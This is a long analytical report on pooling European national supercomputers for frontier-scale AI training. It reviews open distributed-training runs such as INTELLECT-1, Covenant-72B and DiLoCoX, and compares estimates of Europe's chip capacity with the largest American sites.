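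The trend with model size is encouraging, and the penalty for eight sites may well be below 1.25 at frontier scale. But the four-site results stopped improving after 2.4 billion parameters, and extrapolating over a factor of 20,000 is risky. States could reduce the uncertainty with a short test before committing to a pooled run. At 30% utilisation, a machine like JUPITER could repeat Google's 3 × 10²² FLOP run in about 70 minutes. In a day, it could do a run 20 times as large, with its chips divided into eight groups that exchange updates as rarely as distant sites would. A data-parallel run of the same size, for comparison, would take a second day.

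## What have open distributed training runs achieved?

Since 2024, startups and volunteers have trained several models over the public internet and published the results. These runs are the closest existing examples of a pooled run, because the machines belonged to many owners in several countries. The runs used far less hardware than national clusters would, and their links were mostly much slower.

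### The first runs across continents

Prime Intellect began in July 2024 with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, described in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024). The company trained it at four sites, one in Canada, one in Finland and two in the United States, each with eight H100 chips. The links between the sites carried 127 to 935 megabits per second (Mbps). With H = 500, the sites trained for about 67.5 minutes and then spent 5 minutes averaging their outer gradients, so the exchanges took 6.9% of the time. The fastest site also had to wait for the others, because the rented machines had the same AI chips but different processors and memory.

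The team measured quality in longer experiments with four workers and a model of the same size. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500, so its loss was 1.0% and 2.4% higher, respectively. By the conversion in the previous section, that is very roughly equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.2 or 1.6. The step count and batch size imply about 370 billion training tokens, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

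Jaghouar and colleagues also found that DiLoCo starts slowly. With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, it was still well behind data parallelism after 44,000 steps, and four workers would have made better use of the same computation. It matched data parallelism after 88,000 steps. Google's original experiment partly avoided this slow start by using a model already trained for 24,000 steps in one place. States could do the same by running the first part of a pooled run on one cluster.

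Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-1, was nine times as large. It trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 contributors supplied machines in five countries on three continents. The run began with four machines and used up to 14 at once, each with eight H100s. The sites exchanged 8-bit outer gradients every 100 steps, which cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients after every step.

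Each round had about 38 minutes of training. The time for the exchange depended on how far apart the machines were.

| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Share of time computing | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

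The links had a nominal speed of 0.5 to 4 Gbps, but exchanging 10 billion 8-bit values around a ring took 469 seconds, which works out at only about 300 Mbps. A ring is as slow as its slowest link, and the team found that fast links could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. Their software therefore kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones. The private network that encrypted the traffic was also a bottleneck between continents. Research networks with reserved capacity should be steadier.

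Machines joining and leaving caused more trouble than they had in Google's simulations. The software could copy the model to a new machine while the others kept training, but the new machine then showed small spikes in loss. The team instead paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took. This delay was acceptable because new machines joined only every few days. When four of twelve machines disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A pooled run with only five or ten members could lose a third of its capacity if a few of them withdrew together, so it would need regular saved copies too.

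INTELLECT-1 was unremarkable for its size. It scored 37.5 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, slightly above Meta's first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (35.1) and well below the 13-billion version (46.9). All three were trained on the same number of tokens. Prime Intellect did not train a second copy in one place, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of distance from differences in data and design. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. This suggests that distributing the run did not waste most of the computation.

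### Larger models and open membership

Two later runs were several times bigger. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with its optimiser DeMo, which exchanges heavily compressed updates after every step instead of waiting for hundreds of steps. Participants in that run needed approval, whereas Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips join the training of Covenant-72B. It rewarded contributors through a blockchain called Bittensor.

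*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares both models with INTELLECT-1 and three models trained in single clusters. The table shows results from three of the paper's seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D.

| Model | Trained | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
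|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In one cluster | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | In one cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In one cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

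Consilience scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests despite using almost five times as much compute, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The cause is hard to identify. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as ongoing, so the version tested may have lacked the final stage of training on better data that other models get. It also trained partly on program code and on text in many languages, which help little on English multiple-choice tests. The result provides no evidence that DeMo works at this scale, but doesn't rule it out.

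Covenant-72B is the strongest result so far. It did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B on ARC-Challenge and MMLU with little more than half the compute, and somewhat worse on HellaSwag. Meta published LLaMA 2 in 2023, and training data has improved since then. The last 14 billion tokens of Covenant's training data also included many worked instructions, which can raise scores on such tests. After further training for conversation, the model followed instructions better than the chat version of K2, but scored 63.9 on grade-school mathematics problems, against 79.0 for K2. The run shows that strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model to a respectable standard over the internet. There was no matched run in one place, so it is hard to tell how much extra compute the distribution required.

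Covenant used SparseLoCo, with 30 inner steps per round. Out of every 4,096 values in its outer gradient, a contributor sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 0.22 bits per parameter, so one update for the whole model was about 2 GB. Each contributor uploaded its update once to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there, so contributors didn't have to send a separate copy to every partner.

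Training took 20 minutes per round and the exchange 70 seconds, so the chips computed for 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as at most 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up, which is too slow for a 70-second exchange. With 20 contributors, each must download 19 updates, or about 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps and would need more than 4 Gbps to finish in 70 seconds. The numbers would roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a contributor's eight chips separately. Anyone planning a run from this example should therefore assume several gigabits per second per site.

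At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. The organisers capped each round at 20, and the average was 16.9. The learning rate normally shrinks on a schedule fixed in advance. At one point fewer machines were available than expected and the rate would have fallen too early, so the team held it constant for 13,500 steps to extend the run. Late in training, progress stalled until they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. This fits Khaled and colleagues' finding that a smaller outer rate works better when noise dominates.

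### How the organisers caught cheats

Covenant's contributors earned rewards and could remain anonymous, so some had reason to submit fake work or copy someone else's. A system called Gauntlet selected which contributors' updates were used to train the model.

A validator applied each update in a sample of those submitted to the model and measured how much the loss fell on a small batch of text. It also compared each update's effect on the data assigned to that contributor with its effect on random text. An honest update should help more on the assigned data. If it helped more on the random text, the contributor had probably not done the assigned work and received a negative score. The validator kept a running ranking because a single small batch gives a noisy result. It also ran faster checks on all contributors to confirm they were active and had the current model. On average, 24.4 contributors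 submitted updates in each round and the validator chose 16.9 of them. The spare contributors could replace anyone who dropped out.

The software also scaled the updates relative to their median size before averaging them, so that a faulty or malicious update could not dominate the others. Even states that trust each other might want these checks, which would catch a misconfigured cluster as well as deliberate cheating. But testing whether an update lowers the loss on ordinary text would probably miss a subtle backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input.

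### The claim to a 107-billion-parameter model

When Covenant-72B attracted attention in March 2026, a competitor, 0G Labs (2026), disputed its record. The company said it had already trained a larger model, DiLoCoX-107B, with China Mobile in July 2025, and called it the largest decentralised AI model on record.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind this claim, describes a much smaller achievement. The team used 160 A800 chips and limited the connections to 1 Gbps in software to imitate distant clusters. They ran 4,000 training steps on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words. The paper gives the training speed, 3,728 tokens per second, but not the total number of tokens. At that speed, a month of training would cover about 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Covenant-72B trained on, and a trillion tokens would take more than eight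 years.

The DiLoCoX-107B run ended with a loss of 4.20. In the same paper, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 4.27 after the same number of steps, so the larger model had barely begun to benefit from its size. The run was a test of speed and did not produce a usable language model.

DiLoCoX is still interesting as a test of speed. The method divides the model among chips, compresses the outer gradients, and applies each round's average one round late so that the exchange can overlap with training. Over the same slow links, it was 357 times faster than ordinary data parallelism, which processed 10.4 tokens per second. Its loss was almost 8% higher than the 3.90 that data parallelism reached. Qi and colleagues call the drop in quality negligible, but that is large beside the 1% or 2% in most DiLoCo experiments. Most of the gap came from the compression, since the loss fell to 4.02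 without it. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun to train the model again in public, and promised to release the weights (trained parameters) and intermediate versions.

### Models that no contributor holds in full

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every contributor needed enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research wants to include people with a single consumer graphics card. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) made the company's case for splitting the model among contributors instead. One layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 2 GB, which fits on such a card.

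The resulting method, Protocol Models, is a form of pipeline parallelism in which each contributor holds a few layers. If each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a 1,000-token passage creates 8 MB of traffic between neighbouring contributors. Sending this takes about 1.1 seconds at a home upload speed of 60 Mbps, and the backward pass needs as much again. Protocol Models restrict every layer's outputs to a small set of directions, so far fewer numbers can describe them. According to Epoch AI, this cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 100, which would shorten the transfer in this example to about a hundredth of a second.

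Larger models suit this approach better because communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the results passed between contributors, but quadruples the arithmetic inside each layer.

Besides the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, Pluralis has trained one with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers. The run loses part of the model if the only contributor holding certain layers disconnects, so Long expects several contributors to hold each part.

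National clusters have enough memory for full copies of the model, so they don't need Protocol Models for technical reasons. A group of states might still find the approach appealing because no member could leave with a complete model. But protecting the run against the loss of a site would weaken this safeguard. For example, if four states each stored two quarters of the model, the run could survive any one of them leaving, but some pairs of states would together hold the whole model.

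### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

After initial training, developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, software scores its answers, and an update to the model makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, and the machines that do this do not need to communicate with one another.

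Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025), starting from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with a small penalty for missing a target length. Leaving that penalty aside, if 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and training shifts the model towards the correct answers. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model can't learn from comparing them. The system discards these answers and requests more, which adds to the work that distant machines can do.

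Only one trusted cluster updated the model, so there were no gradients to average or copies of the model to merge. The cluster sent each new version to relay servers. The contributors downloaded it from there and sent back text, which uses very little bandwidth.

Each new version of the model was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the contributors, at about 590 Mbps. In the main experiment, collecting enough checked answers for the next update took another 29 minutes. Together these steps took 43 minutes, about as long as two 21-minute training rounds. Training continued in the meantime, using answers generated by the model version from two rounds earlier.

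Using slightly old answers does little harm, because a correct solution is still correct if an earlier version of the model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned as well from answers up to four rounds old as from new ones. Slow machines can take part, since each contributes as many answers as it can. The machines that write answers need less memory than in ordinary training because they don't store gradients or optimiser averages. Over 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and they did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

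Contributors to such a run can cheat by using a smaller model. To prevent this, each machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state after every 32 tokens. A validator then ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. This check is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but must write new ones one at a time. The check tolerates small numerical differences between types of chip, and making the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%.

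Other checks made sure that contributors did not choose easy problems or cut answers short to save work. A formula based on each machine's address determined which problems it got, so the validator could repeat the selection to check it. The validator needed to examine only a random sample of answers, because contributors didn't know which ones it would pick. Contributors caught cheating lost their place in the run and paid a penalty.

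It is doubtful whether the training improved the model much. The next table gives the scores that the developers themselves report.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition, 2024 (AIME) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Mathematics competition, 2025 (AIME) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

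AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem, and random variation in a model's sampled answers can produce a difference of this size. Prime Intellect says large general gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and suggests that a better starting model, or better data and training environments, would help. The model also didn't learn to keep to a requested length. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the system works, but weak evidence about how much a model can learn this way.

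Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. The technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), describes a run that still used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which the trainer and the machines that generate answers work in parallel, because this also saves time inside a single cluster. Prime Intellect specialises in distributed training, but it evidently preferred a single cluster once it could get one that was large enough.

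Clusters that are too slow or too different to share the initial training could still contribute to a pooled run through reinforcement learning. A 25 Gbps link can send a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, in 11 minutes. But every cluster that generates answers needs a working copy of the model, so the partners would have to trust each of those clusters with the model.

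### How fast are open runs growing?

The next table puts the runs side by side. A dash means that the accounts above give no figure.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors | Links | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo (2024) | 1.1 billion | About 370 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4 sites | 0.13–0.94 Gbps | DiLoCo, H = 500 | Perplexity 11.14 (data parallelism: 10.52) |
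| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30, up to 14 machines at once | 0.5–4 Gbps | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit updates | MMLU 32.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 machines | About 0.6 Gbps | Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Small gains over QwQ-32B |
| Protocol Models (2025) | 8 billion | – | – | – | – | Compressed pipeline parallelism | – |
| DiLoCoX-107B (2025) | 107 billion | Not stated, 4,000 steps | – | One team with 160 chips | 1 Gbps, imitated | DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism | Loss 4.20 (data parallelism: 3.90) |
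| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved members | – | DeMo | MMLU 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 0.5 Gbps stated, probably over 4 | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | MMLU 67.1 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier models used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. The internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

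Covenant-72B, which was still training at that time, suggests that growth has slowed. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier, whereas with growth of 20 times a year it would have used more than 50 times as much. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier, and at that rate open runs would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one large new project could change this estimate. But Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a 2025 model.

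The hardware gap between Covenant AI's network and a frontier data centre may be larger than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre.

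Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to judge how far open networks could grow. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the original GPT-4. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these examples that open networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

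Long is more optimistic, and points out that Bitcoin mining already used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. Bitcoin shows that payments can lead many people to buy equipment, but mining chips cannot train models, so an AI network would need people to buy different and scarcer chips.

States already own such chips. At 30% utilisation, JUPITER could do all the computation of the INTELLECT-1 run in 2.3 hours, and that of the Covenant-72B run in about 18 hours.

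## Would pooled national clusters add up to a frontier-scale run?

At 30% utilisation, the AI chips that RAND counts in Europe could together do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is less than the largest published estimate for a 2025 model, and probably a small fraction of what the largest runs of 2026 use. The sum behind it is short:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time ÷ penalty for splitting

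The first term is limited to chips that already exist, because pooling clusters does not add any. Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate, but there is now a measurement from a public machine.

### What JUPITER could do alone

Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes tests on JUPITER by EUROPA, a consortium of the Italian company Domyn and two German Fraunhofer institutes. Their model is a mixture of experts with 952 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active for each token. One copy of it occupied 384 chips, and each chip processed about 1,300 tokens per second. The usual formula turns this into

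6 × 32.8 × 10⁹ × 1,300 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip,

or 26% of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The chips were probably busier than that, because the formula ignores the length of the passages, which here was 65,536 tokens.

The consortium's software at first processed only 90 tokens per second, less than 2% of peak. JUPITER's links between servers are 36 times slower than the link between each graphics processor and the ordinary processor beside it. The engineers therefore moved stored intermediate results into the ordinary processors' memory and rearranged the optimiser to remove most of its communication. Partners with different machines might each have to do similar work before their chips contributed much.

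Gauß-Allianz's *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)* lists 6,000 nodes and 24,000 Nvidia graphics processors for JUPITER, which matches the count of 23,536 given earlier to within 2%. If all of them ran at the measured speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the machine would do

24,000 × 2.6 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This extrapolates from a test on 384 chips to a machine 62 times as large. The copies of the model would have to exchange gradients, and some chips would fail. The exchange need not slow training much, since Nvidia kept 97% to 98.5% of the speed per chip when it scaled from 256 to 1,024 chips, but it used newer hardware, and JUPITER's network is slower.

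The whole machine would also process 270 trillion tokens in that time, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek-V3 trained on. A model with so few active parameters would be a poor use of JUPITER's 100 days. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would suit a model with about 660 billion active parameters.

### Adding the other public machines

The slides for *BOOM scaling laws workshop 2025* (2025) argue for training across Europe's public supercomputers and give approximate chip counts for seven of them. The table's last column converts these counts to H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit speed.

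| Machine | Country | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,000 GH200 | 10,000 |
| Isambard | United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 |
| LUMI | Finland | 12,000 MI250X | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 14,000 A100 | 4,400 |
| Jean Zay | France | 1,500 H100 | 1,500 |
| Total | | | About 54,000 |

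At 30% utilisation, the seven machines would do 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, compared with 6 × 10²⁵ for JUPITER alone. But under Epoch AI's rule, splitting the run across seven sites would divide its effective compute by almost 1.5, leaving the equivalent of about 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding six more countries would therefore give the run only about 55% more effective compute than JUPITER alone.

Small clusters may add nothing. Jean Zay would raise the total by less than 3%, and by the same rule, adding a seventh site loses about 3%. The rule assumes sites of equal size, and the loss is presumably smaller for a small site whose updates get a small weight. Even so, the smallest clusters would probably be more useful for reinforcement learning.

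Getting time on the machines is a separate problem, because hundreds of other projects use them. The most generous public grant so far for a single model gives an idea of what is normal. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, on one or several machines. The Commission chose EUROPA in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The tests that Simpson describes were part of this project and took place at one site, so they are evidence about the speed of a public machine, not about pooling.

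Four of the machines in the table belong to EuroHPC: JUPITER, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo. If they made up all of its capacity, the 2.5% grant would be about 940 H100-equivalents. In a year, at the speed EUROPA measured, these would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the test model on 38 trillion tokens. A pooled run that used all four machines in full for 100 days would need 11 times as many chip-hours as the grant provides.

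The Commission uses "frontier" to refer to model size. The challenge asks for at least 400 billion parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to the compute needed to train a mixture of experts. EUROPA's test model has more than twice that many parameters, yet training it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on would take only 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which JUPITER could do in about five and a half days.

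Researchers have pooled public machines only on a small scale so far. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained across LUMI, Snellius in the Netherlands and Frontier in the United States. The paper overstates the case for this effort by claiming that the allocations supercomputers award are individually too small to train a language model, since the BOOM slides mention an academic model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the practical problem it describes is real. Every centre has its own queue and its own expiry date for unused time, so the software had to let sites join late and leave on schedule. EuroHPC JU also lists a project to train a 32-billion-parameter model across different European supercomputers, giving less weight to contributions that arrive late.

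### All of Europe's known capacity

Public supercomputers are less than half of what Europe has. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, put European capacity in operation at the beginning of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents. The United States had roughly 1.4 million. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, Europe's total gives

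123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

At the 26% utilisation that EUROPA measured, it would be 2.8 × 10²⁶. The next table varies utilisation and precision. An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

| Utilisation | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because 8-bit arithmetic speeds up real training much less than it raises the chips' peak speed. PyTorch's *Enabling up to 41% faster pre-training* reports tests of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Training ran at 651 tokens per second with 16-bit arithmetic. Faster communication raised that to 859, and then switching part of the calculation to 8 bits raised it to 918, a further 7%. Chips that wait for data gain little from faster arithmetic. Two of the large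 public machines, LUMI and Leonardo, also have chips too old to support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

About 40% is the highest utilisation to expect when training a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia reports 1,025 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300, roughly 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak, after months of tuning by its own engineers. The realistic range for Europe is therefore perhaps 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

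These figures don't include the penalty for splitting the run across sites. If the 123,000 H100-equivalents were split equally among ten sites, Epoch AI's rule would reduce 3.2 × 10²⁶ to the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁶, or to 1.5 × 10²⁶ with fifty sites. The organisers would therefore do better to leave out small clusters, even though they would then have fewer chips.

### How far that is from the frontier

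The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Using every chip in RAND's count, Europe would need about 157 days to do that much computation, or about 245 days to get an equally good result with the work split among ten sites. A pooled run could therefore have come close to the 2025 frontier if all of Europe's chip owners had committed their chips for eight months.

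The frontier has moved since then, but it is hard to say how far because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used. If Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year has held since Grok 4, the largest runs would reach 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, more than ten times Europe's 100-day total before the penalty. The trend may not have held, since developers may have used their new chips for something other than one larger run.

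The capacity of single sites is a better guide because it does not depend on what anyone has trained. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second, assuming 8-bit training and 30% utilisation, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. On the same assumptions, all of Europe would do 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, about a quarter as much.

Europe compares somewhat better against Epoch AI's count of 300,000 H100-equivalents for the largest site of late 2025. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that many chips would do only 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which does not match the higher figure well. Even using the lower figure, Europe's known capacity is about 41% of one American site's. That percentage holds at any precision and utilisation, as long as both are the same for Europe and the American site.

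### Why the chip counts disagree

RAND's figures for Europe and the United States total about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts about ten times as many worldwide at almost the same date, and China has too few to account for the difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 5 million to Google alone, more than three times RAND's figure for the whole United States.

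Epoch AI bases its world total on chip sales. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those would have been running if chips take three months to install. The total includes chips in small server rooms as well as large data centres, whatever their owners use them for.

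The other way to count is to list known clusters, as Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* does, using reports on trained models, news articles, press releases and web searches. Such a list misses whatever companies have not disclosed. RAND's figures are about as large as a list would give. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Negele co-wrote, puts the United States at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. So RAND's count most likely covers only known clusters, and Europe could have many more than 123,000 chips.

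Europe's total AI compute is uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. Sales figures put the world total at 16 million H100-equivalents, so Europe's share would be 800,000. Those could do 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits and 30% utilisation, which would put Europe close to the current frontier. But shares like this come from lists of known clusters, and applying one to a total based on sales assumes that each region has the same share of unlisted chips as of listed ones.

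A pooled run could not use most of those extra chips anyway. Many will be in installations too small to hold a copy of a large model, or busy serving customers. Foreign companies own others, since five American firms hold over 70% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many machines from abroad. That paper and similar lists therefore give a better estimate than sales do of what a government could contribute to a pooled run, but the estimate is still too high because it includes private machines that their owners have other plans for. Domyn, for instance, has its own cluster in southern Italy, Colosseum, which is separate from the Grand Challenge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that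 the company borrowed most of the $1.1 billion it raised to expand Colosseum, so it would presumably want a good price for 100 days of its chips.

### Other coalitions and planned machines

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for middle-sized economies with substantial AI resources. They count 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, and 231,000 in China. The G7 figure includes Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom as well as Japan and Canada, so it overlaps with RAND's figure for Europe and the two cannot be added. For each group, the table below assumes 16 bits, 30% utilisation, 100 days and no penalty.

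| Group or site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Seven European public machines | 54,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Europe, beginning of 2026 | 123,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| One of the largest American sites, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
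| Five planned EU gigafactories | 500,000 | 13 × 10²⁶ |
| United States, beginning of 2026 | 1,400,000 | 36 × 10²⁶ |

The gigafactories are the EU's plan for closing the gap. The think tank interface describes five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, four times the size of the AI Factories the EU is already setting up. Abecassis and colleagues expect them by 2027. Together they would roughly match Epoch AI's 2025 figure for Fairwater Atlanta, but splitting a run among the five sites would reduce that by about a quarter. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* argues against spreading the machines out, and says Europe does so because it has no way to share the gains if one place got all the machines. Low-communication training makes this mistake less damaging, but one campus with 500,000 chips would still be better for training.

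Money is also a limit. The EU's €20 billion fund for the gigafactories would cover about a third of each site's capital cost, according to interface. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a single leading cluster will rise from $5.7 billion in 2026 to $20.6 billion in 2028, when one company's cluster could cost about as much as the entire EU fund.

Counting both confirmed and likely capacity, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele project that by 2030 Europe will have 3.2 million H100-equivalents, 26 times as many as at the beginning of 2026, and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe's total would rise from an eleventh of the American total to at most a sixth. All of Europe's chips together could then do 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, far more than training Grok 4 took. But an American developer could match this with a sixth of US chips, in a few places and without a partner's consent.

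Pooling might help some of those chips get built, because it is easier to find electricity for smaller sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele add that requests to connect these sites to the grid can go through different national queues at the same time. If electricity is holding back construction, planning for split runs could allow the 2030 total to be reached sooner. It would not fix the shortage of capital, which they name as the chief reason Europe lags.

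### Could a coalition manage with less compute?

Abecassis and colleagues do not think bridge powers need to match American spending, and they point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came close to the leading ones at lower cost. DeepSeek-V3 partly supports this. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. JUPITER could do that in about six days at the speed EUROPA measured. A coalition that could train models as efficiently as the field's leaders would get much more from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

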